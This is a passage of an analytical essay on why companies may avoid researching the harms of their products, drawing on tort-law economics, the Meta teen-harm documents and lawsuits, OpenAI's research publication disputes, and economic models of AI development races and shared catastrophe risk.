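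The reward is small partly because Alder can use its findings only to set a price. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, had earlier studied firms whose findings could guide how much care they took. To see the difference, forget about prices and suppose that automatic playback is dangerous with a chance of one half. If it is, it does $10 million of harm, unless Alder redesigns it for $6 million. Without a study, the expected harm is 5, so a redesign isn't worth 6. With a study, Alder can redesign only if the feature proves dangerous, at an average cost of 3. The study saves society 2 before its own cost. What it saves Alder depends on the rule that courts apply:

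| Rule | Alder's average cost without a study | With a study | Value of knowing to Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Negligence, judged by what Alder should have known | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Negligence, judged by what Alder did know | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Under strict liability Alder pays for the harm either way, so it gains exactly what society gains. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) attributes the same general result to Shavell: strict liability leads firms to learn as much as they should, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. The last row of the table is troubling because a court that asks only whether Alder acted reasonably on what it knew will excuse an ignorant Alder, since a reasonable firm would not spend 6 to avoid an expected harm of 5. Once Alder knows that the feature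 is dangerous, it has to pay for the redesign or be liable.

In another 1992 article, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can also give people too much reason to become informed, because anyone who meets the required standard of care escapes all liability. The rule in the middle row avoids both problems, but it is hard for a court to apply. Judges would have to decide what a study that nobody ran would have found, and whether a sensible company would have run it.

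### Harm that only the company can prove

Strict liability gives Alder a reason to study only if injured users can win in court. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that victims of toxic chemicals usually can't. She criticised Shavell for assuming that plaintiffs can get their evidence from somewhere other than the defendant. If Alder's own study is the only possible proof, Alder can avoid paying anything by not doing one, even under strict liability. The first row of the table then becomes the same as the last, and knowing is worth −3.

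In the American cases Wagner examined, people who sued over a chemical had to produce scientific research showing that it could cause an illness like theirs. The manufacturer was best placed to do that research because it knew what was in the product and who was exposed to it, and it often kept both secret. If the manufacturer did no testing, outsiders were unlikely to do it instead and the case would fail, a protection Wagner called "immunity for ignorance."

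She also described how testing could hurt a company in court. Some courts excused a manufacturer whose testing had been as thorough as the science of the time allowed. But not every court accepted this defence, and plaintiffs could usually choose where to sue. Even in a court that accepted it, a jury might decide that the testing had fallen slightly short. The company would then lose its protection, and the plaintiffs could use any bad results against it.

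Wagner distinguished gaps in knowledge that a company could fill from those that nobody could. For example, a laboratory would need about six million rodents, half of them as a comparison group, to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. No court can reasonably blame a company for not running that experiment. Wagner objected that courts also held the lack of basic tests against victims, even though manufacturers could have run those tests.

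Wagner's evidence that manufacturers chose ignorance is suggestive but not conclusive. She reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) likewise found that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important ones. Wagner then looked at 43 little-studied chemicals. Patents mentioning a chemical typically outnumbered toxicity studies on it by a factor of ten to a thousand. The number of patents was barely correlated with the number of long-term animal studies (a correlation of 0.09). Of 195 studies on people, 95 percent had authors at universities or research institutes, although manufacturers may have paid for some of the studies.

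Wagner picked the 43 from chemicals about which little was known, so they can't show how common the problem was. A patent that mentions a chemical is also much cheaper than a long-term animal study, so the ratio is less shocking than it sounds. The lack of correlation is better evidence that commercial interest in a chemical didn't lead to testing. Even so, companies may have skipped the tests because testing costs money and customers didn't reward it, and Wagner partly blamed market failures. Some companies may have tested in secret, though she thought this was unlikely to be widespread, given what had happened to firms whose internal research came out in court.

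Wagner's argument applies to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. It is much weaker for immediate injuries and for rare diseases linked to a single product. Someone burned when a phone battery catches fire doesn't need the manufacturer's research to know what caused the injury. Lost sleep and low mood among teenagers are closer to Wagner's cases, because homework, family trouble and other apps can also cause them, and Alder holds the records of who watched what and when.

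Regulation can add to the penalty for researching harm. Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws fail to make companies assess the harm they may be doing, then impose further regulation on those that do. When the stakes are high, she wrote, companies also spend money discrediting public research that points to harm. Such a company gains little from its own ignorance unless outsiders stay uncertain too.

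### Firms that can't pay, and firms with insurance

A company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages a court awards. Suppose strict liability applies, injured users can prove their case, and Alder has only $8 million. Without a study, it expects to pay $8 million half the time, an average of $4 million. With a study, it spends $6 million on a redesign only if the feature is dangerous, an average of $3 million. Knowing is therefore worth $1 million instead of $2 million. If Alder has only $4 million, going bankrupt costs it less than redesigning, so it would not act on the findings and they are worth nothing to it.

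Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, discuss this problem alongside that of the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. In both cases, companies that escape liability take the wrong amount of care. The case of the studio that plans to sell its app within the year combines elements of both problems. By the time anyone can show that teenagers slept badly, its owners may have shared out the money and closed the company.

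Requiring such a firm to do research wouldn't help much if the firm can ignore the results, and insurance is only a partial remedy. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) explains why poor defendants may not buy it. For someone who has $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for damages they could never have paid anyway. Those who do buy insurance find risky activities less attractive, since the premium reflects the whole harm, but they may also take less care if the insurer can't see what they are doing.

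Insurance can make even free knowledge unwelcome. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show this for people who dislike risk, under both negligence and strict liability. In the redesign example, Alder could skip the study and buy full cover at a fair price of $5 million, the average harm. If it runs the study first, it will face a bill of either nothing or $6 million. That is cheaper on average, but an owner whom a $6 million bill would nearly ruin might prefer to pay $5 million for certain. The argument hardly applies to the largest technology companies, which can easily absorb such a bill. It fits a start-up better, although insurers can raise the premium at the next renewal if claims come in.

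### What rivals add

Polinsky and Shavell deliberately assumed that each firm sells a different product. They explain that if all firms sold the same one, each firm's published findings would also affect the others, which would distract from what they wanted to study. Their firms therefore don't compete for customers. None of the reasons for ignorance given so far depends on a rival, so none is evidence of a multipolar trap.

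Competition can make ignorance more attractive. When Alder was alone and published a finding of $10 of harm, a quarter of its potential customers still subscribed because there was no other app. If Birch sells a similar app that nobody has studied, many of them will switch, even though Birch's app may be just as harmful. Good findings may not make up for the lost subscribers. If Alder shows that automatic playback is harmless, customers will think better of every app that has it, and Birch will gain as much as Alder. But a good finding that applies only to Alder's app could win subscribers from Birch, so competition can discourage research or encourage it. *Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies* (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2022) reaches a similarly mixed result for firms deciding whether to reveal a product's flaws. When only some customers know that there may be flaws, more competition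 doesn't always make firms more willing to disclose them.

The cost of bad findings also affects whether Alder and Birch are in a trap. In the payoffs above, a study cost each app 2, and each lost 3 if both skipped it. Suppose a study also costs the app that runs it an average of *f* in damages and in users who give up video apps altogether. Each app then earns 8 − *f* if both study and still earns 7 if both skip, while the temptation to skip rises from 3.5 to 3.5 + *f*. If *f* is below 1, both would still be better off if both studied, so the trap remains and is harder to escape. If *f* is above 1, both prefer that nobody studies, and a monopolist with the same figures would stop its research too. Like the betting apps, Alder and Birch would then oppose a common rule unless it also limited what the findings could cost them.

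## Harm research inside Meta and OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about harm research inside technology companies comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its researchers studied how the apps affected teenagers, an employee leaked their findings in 2021, and lawyers suing the company have since obtained many more documents. These documents are good evidence that Meta's executives came to see the research as a liability, but much weaker evidence that Meta's rivals gained anything by not doing such research.

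### The leak

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook, as Meta was then called. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles based on them in September 2021. Some of the documents described Instagram's own research on teenagers, including a study in which about a third of the girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies.

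Facebook objected that the Journal had picked out the worst result. It said that for loneliness, anxiety and most of the other problems in the study, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. That was a fair objection. The study was also limited because it relied on teenagers' own judgments of how Instagram affected them, and a girl may blame the app for something that happened at school or fail to notice the app's effects.

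The findings still did the company lasting damage. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general investigated Meta after the newspaper articles appeared. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in August 2026.

According to Fortune (2021), the articles described Facebook as playing down its own research on harm and leaving problems alone because fixing them could slow its growth. The articles didn't fault Facebook for doing the research, but an executive who wanted fewer such articles could also get them by having less research to leak.

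### Zuckerberg's email

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was already considering this on September 15, the day after the Journal's article on teenage girls. He emailed colleagues including Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs. The Verge found the email among papers unsealed in a lawsuit by New Mexico, and 9to5Mac quoted from it. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff." As far as he understood, Apple had nobody reviewing or moderating content, and iMessage had no way to report a message. He also compared Meta with YouTube, Twitter and Snap.

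Zuckerberg cited Apple as an example of what happens to a company that does try. Apple had announced a plan to scan iCloud photos for images of child sexual abuse, then walked it back after an outcry. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* summarises this part of the email and the executives' discussion of what to do with sensitive studies. They considered centralising access to the studies, outsourcing the work or disbanding some of the teams, and favoured centralising access.

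Disbanding a research team ends the research, whereas centralising it lets the company keep learning what its products do while reducing the number of employees who can read and leak the findings. If Meta centralised its research, it was trying to control its knowledge of harm, which is a milder step than giving it up. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

The email is still unusually direct evidence of one of the payoffs. Zuckerberg worried about something close to *f* in the apps' game, the damage that bad findings do to the company that makes them. He thought his company studied social problems more than Apple did and suffered more for it. He wasn't complaining that research delayed Instagram's features or cost too much in salaries.

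On an earnings call on October 25, less than six weeks after the email, he publicly defended the research. He told analysts that Facebook had "an open culture" that encouraged discussion and research on its work, Fortune reported. He may have changed his mind by then, and the email had only raised an idea. But investors who heard the call had no way of knowing that he had raised it.

### Project Mercury

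In 2020, before the leak, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, the best-known study that Meta stopped. It measured the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with other people. These details come from internal Meta documents that US school districts quoted in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the districts allege Meta shut the research down after finding causal evidence that its products harmed users.

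Mercury was a better test than the Instagram study in one respect, because its result didn't depend on anyone's theory of what was making people unhappy. The researchers changed how much people used the app and then asked how they felt.

Meta disputes that it buried the result. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that Mercury was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects. In remarks quoted by Legal Reader, he said the study didn't continue because the pilot failed to do so. An expectation effect is a change that people report because they expected it. People know when they have quit Facebook, so researchers can't use a placebo, as a drug trial would. Someone who has read that social media makes people miserable may well report feeling better after a week away from it.

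This problem affects every study that asks people to quit an app. It's a good reason to distrust the size of the effect that Mercury found, but a weaker reason to stop looking, because Meta could run tests that outsiders can't. A platform can change what some users see without telling them which version they have, as companies routinely do when testing new features.

In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' feeds to see whether their moods changed. When it published the results in 2014, the public was outraged, mostly because it hadn't asked those users for permission. So Meta had some experience of being punished for research before Haugen's disclosures, though that time people objected to the method more than to the finding.

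Mercury dates from 2020, before Haugen's leak, so fear of another leak like hers may not explain why it ended. The school districts' account and Stone's could both be partly true. Managers tend to give more weight to a study's flaws when they dislike its result, so a pilot with the same flaw but a welcome result might have received more money.

### Lawyers and virtual reality

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about research on the company's virtual reality headsets. Two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The group alleged that after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen studies on sensitive subjects, including children. Researchers could bring in a lawyer so that legal privilege might cover the findings, or write up the findings more vaguely. Sattizahn also alleged that his manager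 ordered the deletion of evidence from an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division, including some on young people's safety. That figure counts only approved studies, so it doesn't show whether lawyers stopped or rewrote research, as alleged.

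A similar allegation came before a judge the next month in a separate lawsuit against Meta by the District of Columbia. The District had evidence that Meta's lawyers advised employees to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with its lawyers out of court. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that privilege did not protect these exchanges, because it has an exception for clients who use legal advice to further a crime or a fraud. Judges can apply that exception on preliminary evidence, so she did not decide that Meta had committed fraud. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

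The federal judge who approved the 2026 settlement in the states' case also raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Legal privilege affects whether a company studies harms or skips the research. If lawyers can keep findings out of court, the company can learn about a harm and fix it without giving evidence to the people it injured. This lowers its *f* and gives it less reason to skip the research, but also less reason to fix anything. Rulings like Williams's remove some of that protection, and a company that had relied on it might respond by being more honest or by studying less.

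### The verdicts of March 2026

New Mexico's case against Meta was the first to reach a jury. On March 24, 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that the company had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act, and the penalty was $375 million. The state had argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with its internal research, much of which it kept secret (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*). A Meta spokesperson accused the state of cherry-picking documents.

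The jury found Meta liable for unfair or deceptive practices, agreeing that it had made false or misleading statements, and for "unconscionable" practices, which Fortune (2026) described as taking unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The jury counted 37,500 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for $187.5 million, and the second count doubled the total to $375 million. New Mexico had asked for more than $2 billion, based on an average of 208,700 teenage users.

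Before the end of the month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for negligence in a case about one young woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., who said that Instagram and YouTube had contributed substantially to her mental health problems. The jury awarded $6 million in damages, citing designs that kept users hooked, according to 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict on June 9, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and by mid-July both companies were appealing.

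New Mexico then won more money without a jury. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that usually covers things like blocked roads and polluted rivers. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to change its apps under a five-year decree. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* quotes him comparing the platforms' effects to factory pollution, an externality that also spreads to people who never dealt with the company. Meta said it would appeal both this ruling and the jury's earlier verdict.

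The larger case, which the states filed in 2023, went to trial in Oakland on August 18 and settled eight days later. The states alleged that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and worries about body image, while the company publicly minimised those risks, according to Fortune (2026). Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and admitted no wrongdoing. It also accepted default time limits for teenagers, an outside auditor and a ban on further misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

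Meta can afford these sums. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The Durango Herald reported that Meta's shares rose about 5 percent in early after-hours trading following the New Mexico verdict. But the payments are far larger than the cost of a research team. If Meta's managers attribute even a tenth of the settlement to their researchers' findings, they could conclude that those studies cost the company more than any others it has run.

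### Punished for knowing, or for hiding what it knew?

One reading of these cases is that Meta lost in court because it looked for harm and found it. Executives at other companies could take that as a warning against starting such research. The other reading is that Meta's mistake was telling parents its apps were safe while its own researchers were finding otherwise. The lesson would then be to publish the findings, or at least to stop giving assurances that contradict them.

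The legal grounds are some help in choosing between these, because only one of the four decisions that courts reached depended on misleading statements.

| Decision | Amount | Did it depend on misleading statements? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, unfair or deceptive practices | $187.5 million | Yes |
| New Mexico jury, unconscionable practices | $187.5 million | No |
| New Mexico judge, public nuisance | $567 million | No |
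| Los Angeles jury, negligence | $6 million | No |

Deception accounts for about a fifth of the $942 million that Meta will owe in New Mexico if its appeals fail. The rest is for taking advantage of children and for harm to the public, and Meta could have owed it even if it had never reassured anybody. Deception therefore explains only part of the liability. Courts mostly punished the harm itself, and Meta's documents were part of the evidence for it. No court made it an offence to do research, so it doesn't follow that Meta was punished for studying harm.

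How much the documents mattered depends on what New Mexico could have proved without them. New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state's account of the case, also mentions repeated warnings from Meta's employees and from outside experts on child safety, so formal studies weren't the only proof of what the company knew. Even if a company closes its research department, its engineers will still notice problems and write emails about them.

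The jury found that Meta had acted willfully, and its internal research probably made that easier for the state to prove. It's hard to show that a company willfully misled people about a danger it never examined.

If Meta had done no research on teenagers, its assurances to parents would have been just as wrong, but they would not have contradicted its own findings. A company can avoid such a contradiction by publishing its findings, saying less in public, or not doing the research. Only publishing helps parents much, and it is also the option most likely to attract more lawsuits. Ignorance will remain a good defence unless courts punish companies for safety claims with no research behind them, as well as for claims that their research contradicts.

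### Did rivals gain?

This is a multipolar trap only if a company that skips harm research gains an advantage over rivals that do it. Apple is a poor comparison because it makes most of its money from selling devices. iMessage carries private messages, and Apple has no feed of strangers' posts arranged to keep teenagers watching. Apple could stop all research on social harm without taking any users from Instagram. AppleInsider, an outlet that covers Apple and is hardly neutral, dismissed Zuckerberg's comparison as another of his "logical fallacies" about the company.

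Zuckerberg also hedged, saying that Apple didn't "seem" to study these things, as far as he understood. Even the head of one of the world's largest technology companies was guessing about another company's research, which is the same difficulty Alder and Birch had in holding each other to a promise. He may have been wrong about Apple, but even a mistaken belief that others are skipping harm research can be enough to make a company consider skipping it too.

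YouTube, Twitter and Snap are better comparisons, because they compete with Instagram for the same people's time. But nothing in the email indicates that any of them had gained users by doing less research. After Meta's research leaked, its revenue still grew, from about $118 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2025. It might have grown faster without the leak, but the court papers contain no basis for estimating how much.

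If Zuckerberg was right that YouTube did less research, that didn't keep it out of court either. The Los Angeles jury found YouTube's owner liable alongside Meta. By August 2026, more than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts had filed public nuisance suits against social media companies. This litigation looks a lot like the shared loss in the apps' game, but it isn't a clean example because plaintiffs are suing over harm that the companies caused, and in Meta's case over harm that it had studied. The research would have prevented the loss only if Meta had acted on it.

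Meta's statement on the day it settled comes closest to a claim about lost users, though it concerns mitigation rather than harm research. Calling on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, Meta said that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." The settlement terms address this concern. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that roughly $5 billion of the settlement depends on rivals accepting equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also cut the default daily limit from two hours to one. A new app could undo the arrangement if at least 5 million teenagers spend half an hour a day on it for four months.

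Meta had an obvious interest in burdening its competitors, but the claim is plausible for time limits. A teenager whose Instagram locks after two hours will notice and may open TikTok, but won't know whether Instagram's researchers ran a study last year. If a company loses users because of harm research, the cause is probably delay or bad publicity. Meta's papers contain little about delay and no measure of bad publicity.

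This evidence is biased toward companies that studied the harm they caused. Haugen could leak Meta's research only because Meta had done it. If a company avoided the subject from the beginning, historians would struggle to tell whether ignorance had helped it grow. So the lack of documented cases where skipping harm research helped a company win is weak evidence that there weren't any.

### OpenAI's economic research

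At OpenAI, the dispute has mainly been about what its economists may publish. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation in responsible AI development with Askell and Hadfield, left the company in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team he had led, which worked on readiness for highly capable AI, and reassigned its economic researchers. The reorganisation can be interpreted in several ways, and the company went on to do more economic research.

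In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings about AI's effects on the economy, such as the jobs it might replace. At least two members of the economic research team had left, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that he now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

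Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a memo to staff that the company should build solutions and not only raise problems, because it deploys AI as well as studying it. Futurism's *Closed Book* also mentions the memo. OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. It also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own work, and says it supports independent inquiry.

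A second set of claims came in spring 2026, in a New York Times article by Jasmine Sun. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, goes through it in detail. Sun's sources said that Chris Lehane, who joined OpenAI in 2024 and runs its lobbying, had killed or sidelined five research projects:

- the environmental impact of AI
- the gap between men and women in the use of ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and the countryside
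- how ChatGPT steers its users' decisions about careers
- long-run economic forecasts

These sources were anonymous, though most of the other people in the article spoke on the record. Lehane, speaking on the record, said OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics." One of the anonymous sources said more bluntly that the company's rule was to release nothing about a problem until it had a solution.

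Only some of the five projects are harm research. Studying whether ChatGPT pushes young people towards disappearing jobs clearly is, and so is measuring AI's water and electricity use. Counting how many women use ChatGPT is closer to market research, although the result might matter to someone studying inequality. Saunders concedes that long-run forecasts for such a young technology may be premature, so Lehane's preference for applied work over those forecasts could be sincere. That preference is less convincing for energy use, which OpenAI could measure now.

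A rule against publishing problems without solutions can block research on harms that a company can't fix itself. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the company can often fix the fault before it publishes. But OpenAI can't solve unemployment. If it waits for a solution, it may never publish, and governments that might act on the problem will have less information. Withholding a finished study can therefore harm the public as much as not doing the study at all.

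Competition may partly explain this. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that companies in such a cutthroat industry could be expected to cut corners unless their incentives changed. But nobody in these reports describes OpenAI dropping a study because Google or Anthropic had gained by not doing one. Saunders gives a reason that would apply even to a monopolist, which is that policymakers respond better to a company that brings them a tidy proposal than to one that brings them an awkward finding.

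Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and still publishes unfavourable research on its own model, Claude, which makes it harder to argue that rivalry left OpenAI no choice. In January 2026 it published research in which some users regretted personal decisions they had handed over to Claude. It has also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude finished their tasks not much faster than those who didn't, and understood the work less well. Saunders points out that Anthropic is also selective, and that its reputation rests partly on publishing bad results. It could hardly keep publishing them if every unfavourable study lost it more business than the reputation brings in.

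## How a race to be first squeezes out research

Delay matters a great deal when only the leader wins the prize, though it hardly comes up in Meta's internal papers. Suppose a phone maker plans to preinstall either Alder's app or Birch's on every phone it sells next year, a deal worth $100 million. It will pick whichever app is more popular in December. If the apps are evenly matched, each firm has a 50 percent chance, worth $50 million on average. If Alder alone spends three months on a study and its chance falls to 40 percent, the delay costs it $10 million on average, five times the $2 million it pays for the study. If both firms run the study, both are three months late and each still has a 50 percent chance.

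The prize therefore adds 10 to *s*, the business that an app takes from its rival by skipping, raising it from 3 to 13. The temptation to skip rises from 3.5 to 13.5. The prize can even stop firms from doing research they would otherwise do willingly. Without the phone deal, Alder and Birch study willingly if each skipped study costs every firm more than 5. The deal raises that threshold to 15.

Researchers who model races between AI developers have studied how much effort developers put into safety, or how fast they go, but haven't modelled harm research separately. Their results apply to harm research only to the extent that it takes time and resources from the race. Testing a new model for three months before release does this, but surveying its users afterwards mostly doesn't.

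Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, particularly when their systems are similar. But they also found that firms may hold back to learn from what happens to their rivals.

### Teams that give up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability, *c*, between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, *q*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *q* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the safety levels the losers chose.

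A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining number, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. No team can add more than 1 to its score by giving up safety, so when μ is large a weak team gains little by being reckless.

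In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same *q*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *qe*, so it gains ε*qe*/μ.
- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/*n*.

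No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*q* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, safety is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own ability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. If all the teams' abilities are known to everyone, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. For example, if *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the runner-up could then overtake it only by dropping to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. With a narrower lead, it would have to choose a lower safety level.

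For μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both make a disaster likelier. So does more knowledge, which surprised the authors.

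The pattern has exceptions. When μ is 1 and two teams have a hostility of 0.5, a disaster is less likely if all abilities are public (42 percent) than if each team knows only its own (56 percent). Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot. At μ = 5 and the same hostility, with each team knowing only its own ability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

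The dangerous knowledge in the model is about who is ahead, so the result about knowledge is not an argument against harm research. Every team in the model already knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster at each level of safety, so there would be nothing for harm research to discover. The two kinds of knowledge overlap when a lab tests whether its model can write malicious software, because the test result is both a finding about harm and a measure of ability. Ding's laboratories, which kept quiet to avoid revealing that they were ahead, faced the same overlap.

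The teams also choose only once and never see each other's choices in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this point about the model in *Racing to Ruin*. They describe a newer model, by three political economists, as the same kind of race with industry structure added.

### The same resources in more hands

That newer model is about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) gave each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of being first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone.

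Researchers have found that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Hurrying helps any firm succeed sooner, but a firm with rivals also gains a lead over them, so speed is worth more to it. If a company with 100 engineers, 40 of whom test for dangers, split into five companies of 20, each might move three of its eight testers to development. The industry would then have 25 testers instead of 40, even though no one had cut a budget. If all five companies tested for the same danger, they would also learn less from those 25 testers than a single company would.

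Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving it. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

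Some invented figures show how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the other firms, doom is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 60 percent whoever wins. The expected value of the race is then 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 for the winner and −60 for each of the others. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0 to each. But if somebody is going to build it, a firm is better off by 40 if it wins.

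If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the winner would expect −560 and the bystander −600, so winning would still be worth 40 more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result about when to deploy AGI, that a catastrophe that would hit all rivals equally cancels out of their decisions, however large it is. This depends on each firm taking the probability of catastrophe as given. If a firm knew that its own haste made a catastrophe more likely, the prospect of a worse one would slow it down. Research showing which shortcuts cause catastrophes could therefore change what firms do, while research showing only how bad a catastrophe would be might not.

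Fudenberg and Koh note that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. One would expect the heads of firms in a trap to say this, but the statements don't commit them to pausing.

In this model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses once the number of firms passes a critical level. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few rivals may spend part of the extra resources on safety. In a crowded industry, extra resources increase the risk. So a government that gave labs free computing power, hoping they would use some of it for testing, might reduce the risk in an industry of two firms but increase it in an industry of ten.

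### Three labs and a common rule

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race between three AI labs. The race starts when AI can do machine learning engineering by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. A lab uses 5 percent of it for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research, which makes its models stronger. It chooses the share for capability research once and keeps to it.

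The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. It is higher when models are more capable and when they are improving quickly, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

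If the labs survive, each has a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times that. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together.

Finishing one month later lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 0.25 percent because money later is worth less than money now, and by about 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse, for a total of about 2.75 percent. The delay makes the lab's own models a little safer, but they produce only a third of the industry's hazard, so the lab gets a third of the benefit that everyone would get if all three labs waited. It will wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by about 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent.

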